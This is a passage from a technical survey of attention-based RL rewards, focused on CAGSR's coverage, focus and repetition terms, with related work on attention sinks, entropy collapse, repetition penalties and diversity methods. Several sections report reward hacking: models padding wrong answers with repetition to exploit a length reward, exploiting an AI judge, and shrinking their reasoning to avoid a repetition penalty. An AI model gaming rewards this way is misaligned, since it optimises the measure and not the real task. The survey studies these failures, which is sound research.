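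*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest. In the paper's main model, removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged at least 85% of the time on each of four datasets, although that model's attention typically covered ten or fewer sentences. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. The paper concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

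In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, after training, so they hadn't shown that any single model would produce them. Attention was also unnecessary on some of the datasets. On AG News, for example, fixing it to be uniform lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

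Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the learned weights in a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

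As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, this debate mostly concerns BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so it can't settle the matter for transformers with hundreds of heads. Kiruluta and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace to support reading the later layers, but results from models with one attention layer can't support that choice.

Alternative attention weights that give the same output are a bigger problem for a reward than for an explanation. A head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an average of 1. The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same average, but the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.64. Han and colleagues prove that such alternatives always exist when the number of tokens is large enough relative to the size of the value vectors. Focus can therefore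 rise without any change in the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because the model would have to learn parameters that produce those weights.

CAGSR's training doesn't push directly towards such weights. The policy gradient makes a response more likely if attention happened to be concentrated while the model was writing it, and any sharpening of attention for a given text is a side effect. An easier way to score well may be to write text that naturally narrows attention, for instance by copying the prompt one word at a time. Kiruluta and colleagues warn about artificially "spiky" attention and suggest a lower limit on entropy. This limit would reduce the incentive in both cases, though someone would have to choose its value.

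### Attention sinks

Low entropy can also come from an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks in autoregressive language models generally, even small ones. The cause is at least partly the softmax function, which makes the attention weights add up to one even when no token is relevant. In its experiments, models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a function without this constraint instead of softmax.

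*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a convenient place for an attention sink because every later token can attend to it, while it can't attend to any of them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. Models trained without a start marker form a slightly weaker sink on whichever token comes first.

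Sinks may serve a purpose. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) presents a proof that these models need sinks for tasks in which the right behaviour depends on a trigger in the input. *BOS Summary* (2026) points to evidence that the sink carries global information that influences the output. If so, the attention weight on the sink isn't entirely wasted, but it still doesn't indicate which words of the prompt the response used.

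A start marker can greatly affect measured focus. Suppose one comes before the Oslo question and takes 90% of the attention. The entropy is 0.56 if the other 10% is spread evenly across the ten words, and 0.33 if it all goes to "Oslo". Both look much more focused than the sensible even split between the two cities, which has an entropy of 1.92. Removing the marker and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one changes the two entropies to 2.30 and 0.

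Dropping the first token is a reasonable default for ordinary chatbots, but not for every model. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, sinks can move or vanish between passes, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Kiruluta and colleagues don't mention sinks, but their encoder–decoder model may have had something similar, because softmax puts the same constraint on cross-attention.

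### Low attention entropy and unstable training

Very low attention entropy can also accompany unstable training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and language. When it dropped sharply, the training loss tended to oscillate or diverge. They called pathologically low attention entropy "entropy collapse".

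To test for a causal link, they multiplied an image model's attention scores by ten partway through training, which concentrates the attention weights. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. The model recovered when they did it at epoch 50, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change.

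Zhai and colleagues also showed that, for $T$ tokens, the minimum entropy behaves like $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$ when $\sigma$ is large, where $\sigma$ grows with the size of the attention layer's weights and inputs. With 100 tokens, raising $\sigma$ from 10 to 20 lowers this value from about 0.05 to about 0.000004, so moderate growth in the weights can be enough to cause collapse. To prevent this, they rescale each weight matrix so that one learned number controls the most it can stretch a vector. With this change, an image model that had diverged under seven of eight combinations of settings trained successfully under all eight.

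A focus reward favours low entropy, so it could in principle move a model towards this state. But Zhai and colleagues mostly trained models from scratch, whereas CAGSR makes small updates to a model that already works. Many healthy heads have low entropy because of attention sinks, so a sudden fall during training is a better warning sign than a low value. A program that already computes focus can detect such a fall with almost no extra computation.

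### Reading attention in practice

Kiruluta and colleagues write that decoder-only models have cross-attention, but these models have only self-attention, where one set of attention weights covers both the prompt and the response. Applying the focus formula to the prompt's weights without rescaling them rewards the model for ignoring the prompt. Suppose the ten words of the Oslo question together get 1% of the attention, spread evenly. The entropy formula then gives only 0.07, close to a perfect score, because tiny weights add almost nothing. The program should drop the sink and divide the remaining prompt weights by their total. It should also record that total, since the rescaled weights don't show how much the model attended to the prompt.

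There is no standard choice of layers. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used five layers from the middle third of the network, whereas CAGSR uses the last few. Li, Dong and colleagues also sorted the heads by how far back each one attends on average, and analysed the 30% with the shortest distance separately from the 30% with the longest. The two groups behave very differently, and averaging over all heads would hide this.

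Another option is to leave out heads that mainly serve as sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that these heads are specialised and found in highly redundant parts of the network, although removing the start marker can badly damage a model that relies on it. Kiruluta and colleagues recommend choosing layers and heads by how well they perform. This requires a measure of success, as does their grid search over the reward's weights.

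Getting the attention weights takes extra work because standard software for training and running language models uses flash attention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full set of weights. For 8,000 tokens, each head has 64 million pairs of positions, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 131 gigabytes to store all the weights at two bytes each. CAGSR's factual questions are short enough to avoid this problem. A 20-token question with a 40-token answer needs only 800 cross-attention weights per head.

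Li, Dong and colleagues kept a third copy of the model just for reading attention, alongside the copy that generates responses and the copy that learns from them. After a response is complete, the third copy processes the prompt and response together in a single pass, which takes little time compared with generating the response token by token. However, this copy takes up additional memory and needs new parameters after every update. Liu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *OISD*, saved memory by using only some steps of the response and, for each step, only the most recent tokens plus earlier ones at regular intervals. Such sampling would be a poor way to measure focus, because it can miss the one token that has most of the attention weight.

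### Attention alongside a correctness reward

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use attention successfully in training, but whether the answer was correct determines the direction of the update. None of them rewards low entropy by itself.

Li, Dong and colleagues used attention to decide which tokens deserve the most credit. GRPO normally gives every token of a response the same advantage. Their method multiplies it by 1.5 for "anchor" tokens, which many later tokens attend to, and moves some of that bonus to the "preplan" tokens that introduce them, where the model looks further back than usual. In a wrong answer the same tokens get a larger penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

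| Tokens that got extra credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 39.6 |
| Tokens the model was uncertain about | 40.1 |
| Top 40% by attention | 43.2 |
| Bottom 40% by attention | 32.5 |

The random and bottom-40% rows make this better evidence than most that attention contains a useful signal. Further support comes from a separate test, in which the researchers changed one token and measured how much the rest of the solution overlapped with the original. The overlap was lower when later tokens had attended heavily to the changed token (0.53) than when it had received little attention (0.63). The researchers say they don't treat attention maps as unbiased explanations.

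Reinforced Attention Learning, which Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, trains the attention pattern itself. It adds this term to the GRPO loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t \cdot D(p^t_\theta \,\|\, p^t_{\mathrm{old}})\big]$$

Here $p^t_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the attention pattern at step $t$ when the model wrote the response, $p^t_\theta$ is the pattern under the current parameters, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $A_t$ is the advantage. Minimising the loss keeps attention close to the old pattern after a good response and moves it away after a bad one. If diffuse attention led to a correct answer, the method preserves it. At the first update on each batch, the two patterns are identical and the term has no gradient, so it only takes effect once other parts of the loss have changed the model.

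On Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.3% on V*, a test of finding small details in images, and from 81.7% to 86.4% on questions about charts. Tian and colleagues had rewarded the total attention to the image on the same model and gained almost nothing. The benchmarks differ, but preserving whatever attention pattern worked seems to help more than rewarding a particular one.

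OISD trains the attention of a middle layer to match that of the final layer after good responses, and to differ from it after bad ones. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.8 on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with OISD, compared with 55.1 with GRPO. However, OISD also aligns the two layers' next-token predictions, and gives this ten times as much weight as attention, so attention may account for little of the gain.

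The Attention Process Reward Model of Han and colleagues comes closest to scoring attention directly. It is a separate network with about 46 million parameters that takes the policy's attention and internal activations as input and outputs a score. Han and colleagues trained it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, so it learns which patterns go with success, without a built-in assumption that concentrated attention does. During RL, they add the difference between a response's score and its group's average score to the usual advantage, but only for prompts with both correct and incorrect responses.

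Across five combinations of model and RL algorithm, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight samples (pass@8) by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The average accuracy of individual samples rose by only about 0.8 points.

It is less clear how much of this comes from attention. Shuffling the attention data cut the scorer's accuracy at ranking solutions from 78.6% to 62.5% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But Han and colleagues had trained the scorer to give lower scores when attention was disturbed, including by shuffling. Without that part of the training, its accuracy was 76.4%, and shuffling made almost no difference. A comparison on another model, Qwen3.5-2B, is more convincing evidence that attention helps. A scorer of about the same size that used only the activations ranked 84.4% of pairs of mathematical solutions correctly, compared with 91.9% for the full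 version.

The policy's attention also drifts during training, so the scorer becomes outdated. Han and colleagues therefore retrain it periodically on new responses, and each time they need to know which of those responses are correct.

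## Measuring and penalising repetition

CAGSR needs its repetition penalty because coverage and focus don't fall when a response repeats itself. Both are averages over the response, so a second copy of a sentence with the same attention pattern leaves them unchanged.

A model can repeat itself within a response, for example by getting stuck in a loop. It can also repeat what it wrote earlier in the conversation, which a program can detect by comparing the response with previous turns. Finally, it can give nearly the same response each time it attempts a problem. Counting repeated phrases within a response doesn't detect this last kind, since five identical solutions can each contain no repeated phrases.

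### Counting repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens. The repeated n-gram fraction is the share of a response's n-grams that have already appeared in it:

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different n-grams in } y}{\text{total number of n-grams in } y}$$

A response of $|y|$ tokens contains $|y| - n + 1$ n-grams in total. Take the sentence "Oslo is far from Paris and Oslo is far from Rome", counting each word as one token:

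| $n$ | Total n-grams | Different n-grams | Repeated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

A penalty with a small $n$ punishes ordinary grammar, because correct sentences can also repeat short sequences of words. A large $n$ misses loops that vary slightly. If a model repeats a passage but puts a new word in every fourth position, each 4-gram contains a new word, so the fraction of repeated 4-grams is 0. The right $n$ also depends on what counts as a token. With $n = 8$, an n-gram is a long phrase if tokens are words, but fewer than three Chinese characters if tokens are UTF-8 bytes.

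The 4-gram fraction also depends on length. If a model writes "Oslo is far from Paris" twice in a row, the fraction is 0.29, and after ten copies it is 0.89, so the measure easily detects long loops. It is much worse at detecting a single repeated sentence in a long text. Repeating one 20-word sentence adds 17 repeated 4-grams, which is 18% of the total in a 100-word response but only 1.7% in a 1,000-word response.

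Penalising the number of repeats instead of the fraction would fix this, but long responses would lose points for phrases that recur naturally. The Summary Loop used a flat penalty for any repeated three-word sequence. That suited summaries of about 47 words, but almost any response of several pages would incur the penalty.

### Repetition that belongs in the text

Some texts should contain repetition. A song with four 40-word verses, each followed by the same 20-word refrain, has a 4-gram fraction of 0.22 even if no other phrase recurs. Programs repeat variable names and standard lines for handling errors. Proofs use the same wording for parallel cases so the reader can see what differs. A legal analysis may have to quote a clause twice, and paraphrasing it the second time to avoid a penalty could change its meaning.

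Human writing contains some repetition, though usually not much. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that on average 0.5% of the n-grams in human continuations were repeats, compared with 43% for a language model that always chose the most probable next token. A sensible penalty would apply only to repetition above the normal level for the kind of text, which is higher for code than for essays.

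GRPO helps a little because it compares rollouts for the same prompt. If every rollout includes the refrain, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out. But a rollout that leaves out one refrain gains an advantage over the others.

A penalty on repetition can also reward a model for writing less, because a response of $n$ tokens or fewer can't contain a repeated $n$-gram.

### How a length reward led to repetition

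RL can make repetition worse by rewarding something that repetition produces, such as length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on another model's long solutions, then used RL to train it on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward for a correct answer fell from 2 for a very short response to 1 at the length limit, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 for a very short response towards 0 near the limit. This was meant to make the model think for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve.

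The reward for a wrong answer follows a cosine curve, rising from −5 at half the length limit to about −0.24 at 90% of it. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore gain almost 5 points by padding its answer. After enough training, the model did this by repeating text on hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The model exploited the length term even though its reward for correctness was based on a reliable answer key.

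*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploit rewards for longer responses. One of its rewards counts the reasoning actions in a solution, up to a cap that is meant to limit this kind of hacking.

Yeo and colleagues responded by penalising exact repeats of 40 tokens. The program records every 40-token sequence in the response. When a sequence recurs, each token in the repeat gets a reward of −0.05. A 100-token passage that appears twice therefore adds a penalty of 5 points. With this penalty, the model scored better on the test benchmarks and wrote shorter solutions.

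The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far back the repetition penalty reaches, because a token $l$ positions before a penalty receives it with weight $\gamma^l$. At 0.05 points per repeated token, 6,000 tokens of repetition without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) would take 300 points from every token before them, including those in good reasoning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no token can lose more than $0.05/(1 - 0.99) = 5$ points, and tokens more than 500 positions before the repetition lose almost nothing.

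Yeo and colleagues tried three discount factors for the penalty while leaving the correctness reward undiscounted. Scores are percentages:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| RL, penalty with $\gamma = 1$ | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| RL, penalty with $\gamma = 0.999$ | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
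| RL, penalty with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

Mild discounting did best on three of the four benchmarks. The exception, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little. The strongest discount, which tied the penalty most closely to the repeated text, was worse than none on TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro.

The right size for the penalty also changes during training. When the model got fewer answers right, the length reward favoured long responses more strongly, and preventing repetition required a stronger penalty.

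### Repetition without a length reward

Repetition can also rise when the reward is unrelated to length, such as when it favours low entropy in the model's predictions or comes from an AI judge that fails to detect repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, using two kinds of AI judgment as the reward. In the first, a judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. In the second, their own method, a frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and the program added a new criterion every 100 steps.

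| Model | N-gram repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| After training with the fixed list | 13.58 |
| After training with Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 |

The score comes from an open-source tool called slop-score. Repetition increased under the fixed list even though GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. An n-gram count can therefore reveal a problem that a judge misses or gives little weight. Some of the stories also contained stray non-English tokens, further evidence that the model was exploiting the judge.

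Rubric Curriculum RL reduced repetition without penalising it, and human annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Motwani and colleagues suggest that changing the criteria and comparing stories in pairs kept the model's output diverse. The repetition scores can't show which change mattered more, but they suggest that repetition is sometimes caused by a bad reward, in which case improving the reward is better than adding a penalty.

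### When less repetition meant less reasoning

Training against repetition can also remove things worth keeping. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes. Afterwards, 46% of its answers contained 8-gram repetition, compared with 6% of a commercial model's answers to the same questions.

They tried to fix this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other, without a separate reward model. A program built the pairs from the model's own samples. The preferred response had to end by itself, pass a style check and have a repetition rate of at most 3%. The rejected response had a repetition rate of at least 10%, repeated whole sentences or reached the length limit.

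The first round reduced the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output became about three times as long. In the second round, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own clean samples and then applied DPO, which brought accuracy back up to 92.7%.

By the third round only 0.2% of samples were bad, but the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. Of the 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The median was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the first two rounds. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model writing too little to repeat itself.

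Zhang and colleagues traced this to how they had chosen the pairs. On logic problems, their program marked the correct answer with the shortest reasoning as preferred. Across the whole set, the rejected response was longer in 99% of pairs, with a median of 4,918 bytes compared with 634 for the preferred one, so DPO could separate the two by length alone. They changed the rule to require at least a quarter as much reasoning in the preferred response as in the rejected one, and to make the total lengths as close as possible.

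A repetition penalty in RL carries the same risk, because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to repeat itself. Judged by repetition rate alone, the third round would have looked best. Developers should therefore track reasoning length and answer accuracy alongside the repetition rate.

### Unlikelihood training

Researchers were training models not to repeat themselves before RL became common in post-training. Welleck and colleagues argued that the usual training objective was itself a major cause of repetition, because it only raises the probability of the correct next token. They added a loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

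$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of tokens to discourage. The loss is 2.30 if the model gives such a token a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1.

The first version of the method works on human-written text. At each step, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every token that has already appeared, except the correct next one. The second version works on the model's own text and discourages a token only if it is part of a repeated n-gram. Welleck and colleagues alternated these updates with ordinary training, and fewer than 1,500 updates substantially reduced repetition. In human evaluations, the model beat systems that relied on changes to sampling.

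Unlikelihood training is more precise than an RL penalty on the whole response, which makes all the tokens less likely, including the good ones, so that it takes many samples to isolate the part at fault. The unlikelihood loss acts directly on the repeated tokens, but it needs a rule that identifies the bad tokens, whereas RL can use any score for the whole response. The penalty that Yeo and colleagues used is in between, because it is a reward but applies to particular tokens. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) added RL to unlikelihood training.

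### Changing the sampling instead of the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change how they sample from it. These methods adjust the model's score (logit) for each possible next token:

- Repetition, presence and frequency penalties lower the score of any token that has already appeared. They treat a new line in a list the same way as the start of a loop.
- N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a repeated n-gram, so the model can't write a refrain or copy a passage exactly.
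- The DRY sampler lowers a token's score only if the token would continue a copy of earlier text.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested the DRY sampler against the other methods. If the last $m$ tokens match an earlier passage, the sampler subtracts $\lambda\beta^{m-L}$ from the score of the token that came next in that passage. $L$ is the allowed match length, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $L = 2$, the sampler subtracts 2 for a three-token match and 16 for a six-token match, enough in practice to rule the token out. Line breaks, quotation marks and a few other symbols interrupt the match, so the model can still reuse a format.

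On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens:

| Method | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY sampler | 6.5% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% |

Blocking removed the most repetition but also lowered accuracy the most. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points on both GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The DRY sampler had no measurable effect on either score.

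Penalties on individual tokens can also be ineffective, as Zhang and colleagues found with their byte-level model, which has only 384 vocabulary entries. This is probably because almost every useful byte appears within the first few sentences, so the penalty lowers all their scores by similar amounts and barely changes their probabilities.

Changes to sampling are easy to reverse, so a developer can switch them off for code or song lyrics. But they don't make the model less likely to repeat itself, and they can interfere with training, because the reward can't penalise loops that the sampler has removed from the rollouts. Zhang and colleagues switched off their own safeguard against loops while collecting training samples so that the repetition would show up.

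### Repetition across separate attempts

Repetition between attempts matters when a model gets several chances at a problem. Solution coverage, written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of samples $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and estimate

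$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another solves each problem 30% of the time, so on average it scores 30% with one attempt, 51% with two and 97% with ten. The second model is better if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program, but worse for a chatbot that gives one answer.

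Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, raise pass@k with a method called DRY-SFT, which has no connection with the DRY sampler despite the name. It uses no reward at all:

1. The model writes a solution to a programming problem.
2. It sees the problem again along with its first solution, and writes a new one that uses a different approach. This continues until there are five solutions, each written with all the earlier ones in view.
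3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce each of the five from the problem alone, without the earlier solutions or the request for variety.

Nobody checks whether the solutions are correct. The model can already produce unusual solutions when the prompt rules out the obvious ones, and the fine-tuning makes them likely under the plain prompt too. This avoids RL's dependence on what the model samples from the plain prompt.

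Fithian and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and three programming benchmarks. A control model had the same fine-tuning on the same number of its own solutions, but wrote them independently. Pass@100 changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Pass@100, DRY-SFT | Pass@100, control | Pass@1, before and after DRY-SFT | Tree distance, before and after DRY-SFT |
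|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +10.8 | +0.7 | 75.7% → 73.5% | 0.07 → 0.26 |
| MBPP+ | +12.5 | +1.8 | 66.5% → 64.8% | 0.05 → 0.29 |
| DS-1000 | +12.4 | −3.4 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 0.06 → 0.31 |

In the control, training the model on its own output made little difference by itself, so showing the model its earlier solutions matters. DRY-SFT lowered pass@1 on all three benchmarks, but it overtook the original model by the second attempt on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and by the third on DS-1000.

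Tree distance measures how much correct programs differ in structure. It converts each solution into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and finds the fewest edits that turn one tree into another. This number is divided by the size of the largest tree for that problem, then averaged over pairs of correct solutions. Identical structures have a distance of 0. An n-gram comparison would be easier to game, because renaming variables changes many n-grams but not how the program works.

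In the main runs, Fithian and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problems, without using the answers. When they trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose by 6.8, 13.0 and 17.3 points, so the model hadn't just memorised solutions.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, is a simpler way to get variety. On HumanEval+, the best temperature raised the original model's pass@100 from 85% to 91% with no training, about half of the gain from DRY-SFT, which reached 96%. The confidence intervals for the 91% and 96% results overlap. However, raising the temperature produced less structural variety, with a tree distance of 0.18.

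DRY-SFT works best on models whose solutions are already very similar. Of nine models tested, the six with the least varied solutions gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points on HumanEval+, while some of the more varied models lost coverage. Fithian and colleagues tested only programming. They chose to generate five solutions after comparing pass@100 for different numbers, and pass@100 relies on the benchmarks' tests. But the choice made little difference, since every number they tried from two to ten gave a gain of at least 7.9 points.

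### Combining majority voting with novelty

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EVOL-RL, an RL method that adds a reward for variety to the majority-vote reward. The majority-vote reward alone can make the model's attempts more and more alike, because each update favours the answer that was already the most common.

EVOL-RL uses the vote to decide whether a response gets a positive or a negative reward, and novelty to decide how large the reward is. A program turns the reasoning in each response into a vector (an embedding) and measures how similar the vectors are. The novelty of response $i$ is

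$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_i + m_i\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is its average similarity to the other responses on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other response. The program rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 within the majority, and separately within the minority, to give $\tilde{u}_i$. The reward is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

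A response with no valid final answer gets −1. Suppose three responses agree on an answer. Two have nearly the same reasoning, with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each. If no other response is closer to them, the novelty is 0.14 for the first two and 0.40 for the third, so their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A response with a different answer gets at most −0.5, so novelty alone can't earn a positive reward.

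EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for higher entropy in the next-token probabilities, and raises PPO's upper clipping limit so that rare good responses can gain probability faster. Zhou and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on 500 mathematics problems without their answers, and tested it on two sets of competition problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
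|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote only | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

Unlike DRY-SFT, EVOL-RL improved pass@1 as well as coverage. The novelty reward accounts for much of the gain, but its importance depends on the training problems. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8%.

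Solutions with different vectors could differ only in wording, so Zhou and colleagues also had a larger model judge whether pairs of correct solutions used different mathematical approaches. The share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11% before training to 22% after. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

The novelty reward can keep the correct answer from disappearing when the majority is wrong. It doesn't correct the majority, because a correct response in the minority still gets a negative reward. Among training problems on which the majority was wrong, Zhou and colleagues measured the share with at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45% to 38% with majority voting alone, and rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL.

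## Combining coverage, focus and repetition into one reward

CAGSR scores a response by adding its coverage and focus and subtracting its repetition:

$$R(x,y) = \alpha\,\mathrm{coverage}(x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{focus}(x,y) - \gamma\,\mathrm{repetition}(y)$$

Kiruluta and colleagues set α to 1.0, β to 0.5 and γ to 1.0. Focus can easily matter more than coverage, despite having half the weight, because it varies over a much wider range.

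### The training procedure

Training starts from the fine-tuned encoder–decoder model, which has about 1.3 billion parameters and resembles T5 or BART. Each round of RL then goes as follows:

1. The program draws 64 prompts, and the model writes four responses to each. It samples only from the more probable tokens at each step (top-k or nucleus sampling).
2. While the model writes, the program stores the cross-attention of the last few decoder layers and averages it.
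3. The program computes $R$ for each of the 256 responses.
4. A value network estimates the reward for each prompt. Subtracting this estimate gives the response's advantage, and every token in the response gets the same one.
5. PPO updates the model with a clipping limit of 0.2 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.
6. The updated model writes the next round's responses, and its attention determines their scores.

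The objective has no KL penalty, so nothing holds the model near its starting point over many rounds. Kiruluta and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran.

### How the weights rank the running example

Suppose four responses to the Oslo question contain no repetition. One gives 0.3 of its attention to each city, so its coverage is 0.3, its entropy is 1.92 and its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 × 1.92 = −0.66. Another gives 0.6 to "Oslo" and nothing to "Paris", so its coverage is also 0.3, but its entropy is 1.50 and its reward is −0.45. A response that attends only to "of" gets a reward of 0, and one that attends only to "Oslo" gets 0.5.

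Training uses only the difference between a reward and the value estimate, so negative rewards are harmless by themselves, but their order here is harmful. If the value network has learned the average of these four rewards, −0.15, the response that attends only to "of" has an advantage of +0.15 and the even split has an advantage of −0.51. Training then makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

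The weights set an exchange rate between the terms. Lowering the entropy by 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, which is as much as the model could gain by moving all its attention from irrelevant words to the two cities. The imbalance grows with the prompt, because coverage can't exceed one divided by the number of salient tokens, while the maximum entropy rises with the prompt's length:

| Prompt | Largest possible effect of coverage | Largest possible effect of focus |
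|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, 2 salient | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 50 tokens, 10 salient | 0.10 | 1.96 |
| 200 tokens, 40 salient | 0.025 | 2.65 |

Real responses from a fine-tuned model probably differ much less than these extremes. Each term's effect on training depends on how much it varies among responses to the same prompt, which Kiruluta and colleagues don't report. Their questions had only 5 to 20 tokens, so the imbalance in their experiments would have been at the milder end.

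The repetition penalty is also hard to place on this scale. The original paper describes a measure based on the number of repeated n-grams, without giving $n$ or saying whether the number is divided by the total. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025), a follow-up on longer interactions, describes it as a fraction. A fraction can subtract at most 1, so a response that attends only to "Oslo" and loops until it reaches the length limit would still score at least −0.5, higher than the even split with no repetition. With a raw count, two repeated n-grams would outweigh anything coverage and focus can contribute on this question.

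### Putting the terms on a common scale

One remedy is to give both attention terms a range from 0 to 1. Multiplying coverage by the number of salient tokens gives the total share of attention those tokens receive. Focus becomes $1 - H/\log n$, where $H$ is the attention entropy and $n$ is the number of prompt tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also divides attention entropy by the logarithm of the context length, so that it doesn't rise just because the context is longer.

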